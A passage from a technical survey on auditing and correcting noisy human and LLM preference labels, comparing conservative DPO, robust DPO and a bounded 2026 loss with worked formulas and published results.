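If every reference error repeats an error in the pool, $q = \eta$ and the noise rate is $d + \eta$, or 30%. The uncorrected figure of 20% is right only if exactly half of the reference errors are repeats. A correction has to multiply the preference signal by 1.3 at 12.5% noise and by 2.5 at 30% noise.

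Shared biases push an audit towards the bottom row. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair where the first annotator prefers the longer answer although the shorter one is better, and two reviewers who also like long answers approve the label. Suppose a label starts with an 80% chance of being right, and each reviewer independently approves 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. Two approvals would raise the chance to 98%. But if both reviewers approve the label because they like long answers, whether or not it is right, the chance stays at 80%. The paper proves that a method assuming independent judgments can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

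Asking the same language model to judge an item again has a similar weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested seven open-weight models on 250 items and found that repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting.

Medical researchers have long had to test new diagnostics against imperfect ones. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example in which a classifier finds 80% of true cases and the reference is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and one item in ten is a true case, the classifier appears to find only 50%. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, correlated errors instead raise a test's apparent detection rate from 80% to 96%. A detector of wrong preference labels can likewise look worse or better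 than it is when the reference labels contain errors. The standard corrections compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were dependent.

### Biases that people and language models share

People and language models share some biases, though often to different degrees. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority on 39% of pairs. Reward models differed from people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, but on only about 15% of those that tested list formatting. The labels in the reward models' training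 data also favored lists. When only one answer was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. Reward models resembled people on flattery, but language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The results for length are similarly mixed. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than human annotators', while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. When people called a pair a tie and a judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. In a small test of formatting in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose answers with headers and bullet points 57% of the time, with a margin of 13 points. Four of the five language models chose them 17 to 40 points more often.

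Answers that only look authoritative can also mislead both human and language-model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fake references and rich formatting sway both.

These findings suggest that human auditors would catch many of the errors an LLM judge makes because of jargon or flattery, but would miss more of those caused by formatting. The true noise rate would then lie between the estimate that assumes independent errors and the one that assumes fully shared errors.

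A preference for long answers isn't always a mistake. A good legal answer may be longer because it covers exceptions. To separate length from quality, *JudgmentBench* (2026) regenerated the lower-quality answer in each pair to reverse which answer was longer, then had returning annotators judge 300 of these pairs. An auditor could do the same with a few dozen pairs. If annotators switch their preference when only the length changes, length is affecting their labels.

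### Measuring the reference's own errors

An auditor can measure η by mixing in control pairs whose correct label is known, such as pairs where one answer contains a planted calculation error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in image benchmarks, used similar controls to measure its annotator's error rates. Correcting for those error rates raised one estimate of the share of wrong labels from 39% to 47%. That estimate came from automated judges checked against the annotator.

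Controls are most useful when they resemble the pairs that the pool gets wrong. Write $\eta_w$ for the reference error rate on pairs with a wrong old label and $\eta_c$ for the rate on pairs with a correct one. Then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d-\eta_c}{1-\eta_w-\eta_c}.$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for people who check a model's answers, and Sherwin's *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) does so for medical tests. If $\eta_w = \eta_c$, the formula reduces to the one for independent errors. If the careful annotators never contradict a correct label but miss a third of the wrong ones, the formula gives 30%. To estimate $\eta_w$, the controls should therefore include pairs where the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident.

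Easy controls will make the estimate of η too low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient validation set can lead to a wrong correction when some items are harder than others. Its remedy is to draw the validation items by the same random design as the main sample. For preference pairs, this means establishing the correct labels for a random subset of the audit itself, perhaps by having specialists check the answers line by line.

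If the auditor can only put a floor under the annotators' accuracy, the result is a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive bounds that hold however the errors depend on each other. Suppose the careful annotators contradict at least a share $u$ of the wrong labels and confirm at least a share $v$ of the correct ones. Then

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{d+v-1}{v}\right) \le \varepsilon \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{u}\right).$$

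With $u = 70\%$, $v = 90\%$ and $d = 20\%$, the noise rate is between 11% and 29%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that, without outside information about accuracy, any rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with the verdicts of a panel of language models, no matter how large the panel is or how often its members agree.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method that needs no known answers but makes a stronger assumption. It combines three or more imperfect labels per item and requires their errors to be independent once the true label and the item's observed features are fixed. Labellers can therefore share a bias if the analyst measures its cause. For preference pairs, the obvious features are the difference in length and the formatting of each answer. A shared bias that no feature captures would still distort the result.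 Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and varying the prompts, and they use labels beyond the third to test the assumption.

A labeller from another model family can reveal errors that the pool and reference set share. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a single generator produced both the training labels and the "gold" test labels. Comparing the two would have missed any mistake the generator made consistently. A model from a different family disagreed with the gold labels on 37 of 1,065 items. This check may become less effective as models improve, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

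### Disagreement without a mistake

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer wins with some probability $p$. Two honest labels drawn independently from that probability differ when one favours each answer, which happens with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

At $p$ of about 0.89, this is 20%. An audit of 400 pairs could therefore find 80 disagreements even if no labels were corrupted. It would also find about 80, on average, if 60% of the pairs had an obvious winner and the other 40% were toss-ups.

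People do change their minds in this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer on 68% of them. If the other 32% were all reversals, the 68% would match $p = 0.8$ on every pair, though some participants may have switched to or from a rating of "about the same". Experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) agreed less when the systems they compared were closer in quality, as Bradley–Terry predicts. A fixed rate of careless errors would not produce this pattern.

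Gao and colleagues count this variation as noise and Liang and colleagues don't, and other papers are also divided. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, follow what they call standard practice and assume that the truly better answer wins with probability 1, so every label against it is an error. Chowdhury and colleagues start from a Bradley–Terry probability and then add label flips.

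The assumption that the better answer always wins fits poorly with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a probability of 1 only if the gap in scores is infinite. Wang and colleagues rely on this assumption to prove that their loss still finds the right solution when the assumed noise rate is too high. If clean preferences vary, assuming too high a rate makes the model overconfident, as in the earlier comparison of assumed rates.

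An auditor can separate extra noise from natural variation by collecting two independent careful labels per pair. Let $g$ be the rate at which these two labels differ. If corruption strikes all pairs at the same rate and independently of the other labels,

$$\frac{1-2d}{1-2g} = \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\eta}.$$

Here ε and η count only the errors added to honest preferences. Natural variation affects $d$ and $g$ equally, so it cancels. If $d$ and $g$ are both 20%, the old labels are no noisier than the careful ones. If $d$ is still 20% but careful annotators disagree with each other on only 10% of pairs, the noise rate in the old labels is 12.5% if the careful labels contain no added errors, and about 16% if 5% of the careful labels are wrong. This method would still not detect shared bias.

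### Noise or different values

People disagree on many pairs because they want different things. For example, one person prefers blunt advice and another prefers tact. There are two positions on what to do with such pairs.

Cao and colleagues assume a hidden collective preference and describe structured disagreement as "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that learns a single preference model. The best argument for treating disagreement as noise is that a reward model gives each answer one score for a given prompt, so it can't satisfy two groups who rank the answers in opposite orders. Some rule has to combine their labels, and a collective preference makes that rule explicit. Much of the disagreement also may not reflect lasting values, since people often contradict themselves after three days.

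The algorithm can't distinguish a dissenter from a careless annotator, because it estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit the collective preference. Someone who consistently applies a minority standard will look unreliable, and once the model is confident enough, training will push it towards the opposite of that person's choice. Majority votes in a reference set have a similar effect. If honest labels on a type of pair split 70 to 30, a reference set of majority votes would mark 30% of the pool's labels on those pairs as wrong. Correcting for that rate would teach the model that the majority's answer is always preferred.

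The opposing view is that the labels record different values, which denoising would erase. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) allows the "true" label to differ between annotators on value-laden tasks. Some of the best evidence comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three mental-health experts rated AI responses. The strictest and most lenient experts differed by 1.25 standard deviations overall. The correlation between ratings for empathy and boundary-setting was 0.90 for one expert and 0.05 for another. The paper argues that averaging such ratings gives a midpoint that reflects no expert's clinical judgment.

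Three experts are too few to show how common such differences are. A strict rater and a lenient one may still rank two answers in the same order, and a preference label records only the order. Consistency also doesn't prove that a standard is worth keeping, since an annotator could consistently pick the longer answer. Even so, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) is right to caution that differences between human and model judgments may be harmful, neutral or even desirable, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which label to change.

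An auditor can test whether annotators have lasting differences by asking some of them to judge the same pairs again after a few days. If they reverse their own choices about as often as they disagree with each other, their disagreement is little evidence of different values. If they rarely reverse themselves but often disagree with others, flipping the minority's labels would remove a real preference. The auditor should report pairs with this stable disagreement separately and let whoever is responsible for the model's behaviour choose the standard.

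Until someone makes that choice, the noise rate can only be given as a range. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes bounds that cover every defensible classification of ambiguous texts. In the running example, suppose reviewers decide that either answer is defensible in 40 of the 80 disagreements and in 20 of the 320 agreements. The noise rate is then 10% if all 60 contested labels count as correct and 25% if they all count as wrong.

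### When experts cannot judge the answers

On difficult tasks, even specialists may be unable to tell which answer is better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Agreement beyond chance was only moderate even for law (0.50) and science (0.48), and it was lower for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35).

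*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Human experts agreed on whether a point in a review was significant at 0.44 on AC1, a measure of agreement that adjusts for chance. Three AI reviewers agreed with each other at 0.83–0.88, but with humans at 0.43–0.55. The paper reports no direct evidence on whether the AI reviewers' shared standard is closer to the truth.

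If each pair has a correct answer, disagreement between experts puts a lower limit on their error rates. When two experts disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their disagreement rate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to limit how accurate the weakest expert can be. It cites 80% agreement among human judges in MT-Bench, and two experts who disagree on the other 20% of pairs have an average error rate of at least 10%. For the research reports, where two experts disagree on about 29% of pairs, the average is at least 14%. Agreement sets no upper limit on error rates, because the experts may all be wrong on the same pairs.

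*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) gives the same instructions to a second pair of annotators who took no part in creating the reference labels. These annotators have relevant expertise and label a small sample with no time limit, so their remaining errors are more likely to come from the task than from haste. An auditor could use the same procedure to find topics where careful annotators can't reproduce each other's labels. Collecting more votes on those topics may make the majority label more stable without making it more accurate.

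The remaining option, as with arithmetic and code, is to narrow the question to something an annotator can verify. In the scientific reviews, humans and AI reviewers agreed much better on correctness, at 0.77–0.86, than on significance. However, verified facts don't always settle a preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. If the pool's labels are meant to reward safe advice, checking each answer against those criteria gives a better reference than asking an expert which one they prefer.

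Suppose 150 of the 400 audited pairs depend on something the auditor can verify, and 30 of those have a wrong label. The noise rate among these pairs is 20%. If the auditor assumes nothing about how well annotators judge the other 250, the overall noise rate could be anywhere from 7.5% (if none of the 250 labels are wrong) to 70% (if all of them are). Only evidence about the annotators' accuracy on the unverified pairs can narrow that range.

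## Correcting the training loss with one noise rate

An audit gives a practitioner a noise rate, or a range of plausible ones. The simplest way to use it is to put a single assumed rate, ε′, into the training loss and correct every pair in the same way. Conservative DPO and robust DPO (rDPO) both do this, but they change the loss in opposite directions. A newer loss from 2026 uses the same rate and avoids the main weakness of rDPO. All three need only this one number from the oracle.

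To compare them, let $m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ be the margin, meaning the reward of the answer labelled as better minus the reward of the other one. The DPO loss on a pair is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, and reversing the label changes it to $\ell(-m)$. Because $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$, the two are related by

$$\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m.$$

The same formulas work for a reward model, with $r_\phi$ in place of $\hat r$.

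### Conservative DPO

If a label has probability ε′ of being wrong, a cautious approach is to train mostly on the label and partly on its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon')\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon'\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon' m.$$

This is label smoothing, an older technique from classification, applied to DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. They add that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained reward models with the same loss and got better results on noisy data than with the ordinary one.

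The extra term $\varepsilon' m$ penalises large margins. On a single pair, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon'$, so with $\varepsilon' = 20\%$ the margin stops growing at 1.39. Training therefore doesn't push the predicted probability of any one label towards 1, which limits how strongly the model can memorise wrong labels.

But conservative DPO doesn't undo the effect of the flips. Noise already pulls the recorded win rates towards 50%, and smoothing pulls the learned win rates even closer. In the earlier example, where flips lower a win rate from 80% to 68%, conservative DPO with the correct rate of 20% would learn 61%, even with unlimited data.

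### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed label instead of adding it, then rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon')\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon'\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon'}.$$

They prove that this loss is unbiased when ε′ = ε, which means that its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To see why, take a pair whose true label gives the margin $m$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is intact and the loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(m)$. With probability ε the label is reversed and the loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(-m)$. The average is

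$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\ell(m) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon^2\ell(m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m).$$

The two terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. Suppose the model scores the truly better answer 2 points higher and $\varepsilon$ is 20%. The rDPO loss is −0.54 if the label is intact and 2.79 if it is reversed. The average, weighted 80% and 20%, is 0.13, the same as the DPO loss on the clean label.

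The proof does not depend on the form of $\ell$, so the same correction works for other losses. Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to reward models and to two alternatives to DPO, called IPO and SLiC.

Each loss also changes how strongly a pair pulls on the model. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon'$ from every DPO weight, while rDPO adds $\varepsilon'/(1-2\varepsilon')$. The table shows the results for the example pair, and its last column gives the average pull towards the better answer when 20% of labels are reversed.

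| Loss | Weight if label is correct | Weight if label is reversed | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |

Only rDPO reproduces the average pull of +0.12 that DPO would have on clean labels. It pulls harder in the wrong direction on each reversed label, but correct labels are four times as common, so the average still matches.

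### No lower bound, and a price in data

The identity $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$ turns the rDPO loss into

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'}\,m.$$

As the margin grows, $\ell(m)$ approaches zero but the second term keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. However large the margin gets, the weight on a pair never drops below 1/3 with ε′ = 20%, or below 2 with ε′ = 40%.

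When the noise rate is right, the effects of correct and reversed labels balance out on average. However, each training pair usually has only one recorded label, so a model large enough to raise the margin on each pair separately can lower its training loss without limit, and it will fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded. A practitioner has to rely on a short training run or some other limit.

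The correction also makes the loss noisier. By Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula, the standard deviation of the corrected loss on a pair is $|m|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the example with a margin of 2, this is 1.33, about ten times the clean loss of 0.13 that the corrected loss estimates.

rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach a given quality as DPO needs with clean labels. This result holds for models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a fixed set of features, if answers from the starting model vary enough across those features. For neural networks in general, the error bound contains a term that more data doesn't remove.

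| Noise rate ε | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels | Clean pairs that 100,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |

These figures compare two upper bounds on the error, so they are only a rough guide. The earlier vote-counting example gave higher multiples, nearly 4 at 20% noise and almost 40 at 40%, because it also included the higher variance of noisy labels. Most of this increase comes from the noise rather than rDPO, since plain DPO learns from the same weakened signal.

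### When the assumed rate is wrong

The proof above requires ε′ = ε. Repeating its calculation with two different rates gives the average loss on a pair:

$$(1-w)\,\ell(m) + w\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + w\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'}.$$

If ε′ is too low, the weight $w$ on the reversed label is positive, and the model learns as if a share $w$ of the labels were still wrong. If ε′ is too high, $w$ is negative, and the average loss favours larger margins than clean labels would justify.

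The table shows the result when the true noise rate is 20%. The assumed rates of 11% and 33% are the ends of the interval from an audit of 50 pairs, and 16% and 24% are the ends of the interval from an audit of 400.

| Assumed rate ε′ | Weight $w$ | Learned probability for an answer that wins 80% of clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | +0.20 | 68% |
| 11% | +0.12 | 73% |
| 16% | +0.06 | 76% |
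| 20% | 0 | 80% |
| 24% | −0.08 | 85% |
| 33% | −0.38 | No finite optimum |

In the last row, the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model keeps growing more confident as long as training continues. The same happens on every pair whose better answer wins more than about 78% of clean comparisons. With ε′ = 24%, it happens only above 93%.

Overestimating the noise rate therefore does more harm than underestimating it. The denominator $1-2\varepsilon'$ shrinks as ε′ rises, so an error of the same size has a larger effect when ε′ is too high. Assuming 11% is nine points too low and gives a weight of +0.12, while assuming 29% is nine points too high and gives −0.21. With a rate that is too low, the loss still has a minimum and the model is at worst underconfident, but a rate that is too high can remove the minimum. Raising ε′ from 20% to 33% also increases the size of the negative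 weight on each pair from 0.33 to 0.97, which makes a flexible model more likely to memorise wrong labels.

It is also easy to overestimate the noise rate, because an audit can count the careful annotators' own mistakes as noise. In the earlier example, where 20% disagreement meant a true noise rate of 12.5%, putting the raw 20% into rDPO gives $w = -0.125$. If all of that disagreement came from honest differences in preference and no label were corrupt, $w$ would be $-0.33$.

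A cautious practitioner can choose ε′ near the lower end of the audit's interval. If the interval is 16–24% and the true rate lies within it, choosing 16% keeps $w$ between 0 and +0.12. Choosing 20% keeps $w$ closer to zero, between −0.07 and +0.07, but allows negative weights.

Another safeguard is to clip the margin in the correction term at some maximum size $M$:

$$\ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'}\,\text{clip}(m, -M, M).$$

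This loss has a lower bound and, if ε′ is correct, is still unbiased for margins between $-M$ and $M$. Outside that range, the correction no longer fully offsets the reversed labels, so those labels tend to pull the margin back. With $M = 3$, ε = 20% and ε′ = 33%, the answer in the last row of the table would get a learned probability of 95%. That is still too high, but the margin no longer grows without limit. However, the practitioner has to choose $M$, and a low value will make the model underconfident on pairs with an obvious winner.

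### A bounded loss from 2026

Wang and colleagues use the noise rate differently, in a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their derivation amounts to predicting the recorded label instead of the clean one. If the model gives the clean label probability $\sigma(m)$, the recorded label has probability $(1-\varepsilon')\sigma(m) + \varepsilon'\sigma(-m)$. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives their loss:

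$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}}(m) = -\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon'}{1-\varepsilon'}.$$

The paper calls the corrected loss the unbiased reward model (URM) loss when it trains a reward model, and unbiased DPO (UDPO) when it trains the language model directly.

Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same likelihood and rejected it as biased, because its average over the flips differs from the clean DPO loss. Both papers are right, because they use "unbiased" in different senses. When ε′ = ε, the average rDPO loss equals the clean loss for every model, while the average UDPO loss differs from the clean loss but has its minimum in the same place. For example, with a noise rate of 20%, the model must give the answer a clean probability of 80% to match a recorded win rate of 68%.

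UDPO has the advantage of a bounded loss, which stays between 0 and 1.39 when ε′ = 20%. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, a reversed label has weight 0.23, compared with 0.88 in DPO and 1.21 in rDPO. The weight falls towards zero as the model becomes more certain that a label is wrong. This protects the model from labels that strongly contradict its predictions, but the model will also learn little from a correct label when its prediction is confidently wrong.

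Wang and colleagues regard the noise rate as unobservable in practice, so they tune $a$ instead of estimating the rate. They try values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to assumed noise rates of 29%, 38% and 44%. They evaluate on the first 1,000 test samples of each dataset and describe no separate validation set for choosing among the three values. They suggest that other practitioners use $a = 0.8$ with a rescaled version of the loss. At that setting the largest possible weight is 0.056, so the rescaling multiplies the loss by about 18 to bring that weight back to 1.

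Wang and colleagues suggest such a high value because of a result they call downward compatibility. According to their lay summary, the model still learns the true preferences even if the practitioner overestimates the noise. The proof works only if clean preferences never vary. When they do vary, a high setting has a large effect. At an assumed noise rate of 44%, the loss is lowest when the model predicts with certainty that an answer will be preferred if it wins more than 56% of recorded comparisons.

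Under Wang and colleagues' own assumption, the average rDPO loss with too high a noise rate also falls as the margin on the true label grows, so its optimum ranks every pair correctly too. They nevertheless write that rDPO lacks downward compatibility. In practice, rDPO differs from UDPO in that its loss keeps falling instead of leveling off.

### The original tests of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task with a nearly perfect oracle. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, learned to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews to determine the true labels. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then reversed the labels on 40% of them at random. The training set had 10,000 pairs.

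After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The DPO run on noisy labels was unstable, with a mean reward of 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400, while rDPO stayed at 0.99 throughout. When the researchers trained reward models and then used reinforcement learning, the corrected loss reached 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78.

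These conditions suit rDPO unusually well, since the flips were uniform and every pair had a clear winner. The main text doesn't give ε′ for this test, but the experimenters knew the flip rate because they had set it. The task was also easy. rDPO matched training on clean labels within the first 200 steps, when the model had seen 3,200 pairs, equivalent to only about 130 clean ones by the formula above.

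The second test used the dialogues in Anthropic's HH dataset. The researchers set ε′ to 0.1 for rDPO, a value chosen by tuning, and used the same value for conservative DPO. They measured how often each model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers, and by what percentage this win rate improved on the starting model's.

| Model trained | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama-2-13B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
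| Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO has a smaller advantage here than on the film reviews, though the researchers added no noise in this test. The comparison also favours rDPO, because they tuned ε′ only for that method and did so on data from the same test set they drew the evaluation data from.

### Later tests of rDPO and conservative DPO

Other researchers have since used both methods as baselines for their own, with mixed results. Kong and colleagues randomly flipped some of the preference labels in two datasets, Golden HH and OASST1 (conversations from the OpenAssistant project). The table gives their results for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on a test-set measure they call reward accuracy.

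| Dataset | Loss | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH | DPO | 93.2% | 85.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| Golden HH | Conservative DPO | 97.2% | 92.6% | 81.1% | 66.7% |
| Golden HH | rDPO | 96.5% | 95.7% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| OASST1 | DPO | 66.9% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| OASST1 | Conservative DPO | 67.3% | 61.4% | 54.9% | 49.2% |
| OASST1 | rDPO | 64.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 45.2% |

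On Golden HH, rDPO kept most of its accuracy even when 40% of the labels were flipped. It did better with the larger Llama-2-7B, scoring 90.5% at that rate while DPO scored 53.2%. On OASST1, rDPO scored below plain DPO at every flip rate. Three of the four gaps were 2 to 3 points, about the margin of error for a test set of 951 samples, but the gap at the 40% rate was 7 points.

The difference probably arises because OASST1 is harder to learn. Even with only 10% flips, DPO reached just 67% there. A shortage of pairs doesn't explain it, since OASST1 had more training data than Golden HH (17,939 samples against 12,066). When a model finds a pattern that many pairs share, the correct labels outweigh the reversed ones, as the proof for rDPO requires. Without such a pattern, the model has to fit pairs individually, and the missing lower bound then makes it more likely to memorise wrong labels.

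In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026), Qu, Li and Yuan trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and on HH. For 800 test prompts, GPT-5.1 compared each method's output with the output of plain DPO trained on the same noisy labels. It could also declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean that DPO was better. The win-score, which accounts for ties, is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means that wins and losses were equal. The tie and loss rates below follow from the reported win rates and win-scores.

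| Dataset and flips | rDPO: win / tie / loss | rDPO win-score | Conservative DPO: win / tie / loss | Conservative DPO win-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 45 / 42 / 13% | 1.33 | 14 / 50 / 36% | 0.78 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 54 / 34 / 12% | 1.41 | 11 / 53 / 36% | 0.76 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 52 / 36 / 11% | 1.41 | 11 / 63 / 26% | 0.85 |
| HH, 20% | 45 / 36 / 19% | 1.25 | 19 / 42 / 39% | 0.79 |
| HH, 30% | 50 / 33 / 17% | 1.33 | 14 / 50 / 35% | 0.79 |
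| HH, 40% | 41 / 39 / 19% | 1.22 | 13 / 65 / 22% | 0.91 |

On TL;DR, rDPO won about four times as often as it lost, while conservative DPO lost more often than it won in every row.

Wang and colleagues compared the same methods with UDPO and found that they ranked in a similar order. GPT-5 judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's. The first two rows of the table average results on HH and TL;DR with 0, 20 and 40% of labels flipped, and the last two show results on UltraFeedback without added flips.

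| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4% | 70.7% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 65.9% | 63.6% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4% | 63.1% | 72.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 56.3% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 60.6% |

rDPO already achieved most of UDPO's improvement over DPO, except on Qwen-3-8B, where UDPO roughly doubled a small gain. A win rate based on 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the differences of about 2 points on UltraFeedback are weak evidence that UDPO is better. The researchers tried three settings for each method at every noise level. In a small check on HH with 40% of the labels flipped, three people judged 100 answers from each model and put UDPO 5 points ahead of DPO, while GPT-5 put it 9 points ahead.

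The total noise rate is also higher than the rate of added flips, because HH and TL;DR contain errors of their own. If 25% of HH labels are already reversed, as the relabelling by Yeh and colleagues suggests, adding 20% of random flips gives a total of 35%, and adding 40% gives 45%. Assumed rates of 38% or 44% may therefore not have been overestimates in these experiments, so good results at those settings are weak evidence that overestimating is harmless.

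Correcting the loss helped less when Wang and colleagues trained reward models and used them to pick the best of 20 answers. Llama-3.2-3B's average win rate across HH and TL;DR was 75.5% with the ordinary loss, 75.7% with either label smoothing or the rDPO correction, and 79.4% with URM. On UltraFeedback, the rDPO correction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 68.9% to 63.6%, while URM reached 72.5%. The correction raised Qwen-3-8B's win rate from 54.3% to 63.9%, close to URM's 64.6%. In a full reinforcement learning run on HH with Qwen-3-1.7B, URM beat the ordinary reward model by 5 points without added flips and by 8 points with 40% added flips.

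Conservative DPO clearly beat DPO on Golden HH, but it usually did worse when a judge compared the answers that the models wrote. Part of the reason may be that the tests measured different things. With enough data, smoothing doesn't change which answer the model ranks first, and when data is scarce it can improve the ranking by limiting memorisation. But it keeps the margins small, which leaves the language model closer to the starting model. If preference training improves the answers, a model that has changed less will tend to write worse ones, even if it ranks pairs just as well.

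## Noise rates and weights that differ from pair to pair

The losses compared so far apply one noise rate to every pair. Suppose a pool holds 90,000 pairs on everyday topics, where 15% of the labels are wrong, and 10,000 on tax law, where 65% are wrong because annotators prefer answers that are confident but mistaken. The average is 20%, as in the running example, but a correction that uses this average makes the results on the tax pairs worse.

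### What the average hides

Take an answer that wins 80% of clean comparisons, and suppose the model has enough data to learn each group's win rate.

| | Everyday pairs | Tax pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rate | 15% | 65% |
| Recorded win rate | 71% | 41% |
| Learned win rate, assuming 20% noise everywhere | 85% | 35% |
| Learned win rate, using each group's own rate | 80% | 80% |

With an assumed rate of 20%, the correction divides the recorded lead over a tie by $1-2\varepsilon' = 0.6$. This enlarges the lead without reversing it, so the better tax answer goes from nine points below a tie to 15 points below. No assumed rate under 50% can correct the order, because the divisor stays positive. The everyday pairs keep the right order, but 20% is too high for them, so the model becomes overconfident about them.

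A real model applies what it learns on one topic to others, so it may learn enough from the everyday pairs to rank some tax answers correctly. This helps least when the tax labels are consistently wrong, because the model can then learn a separate rule for tax questions.

### A separate rate for each group

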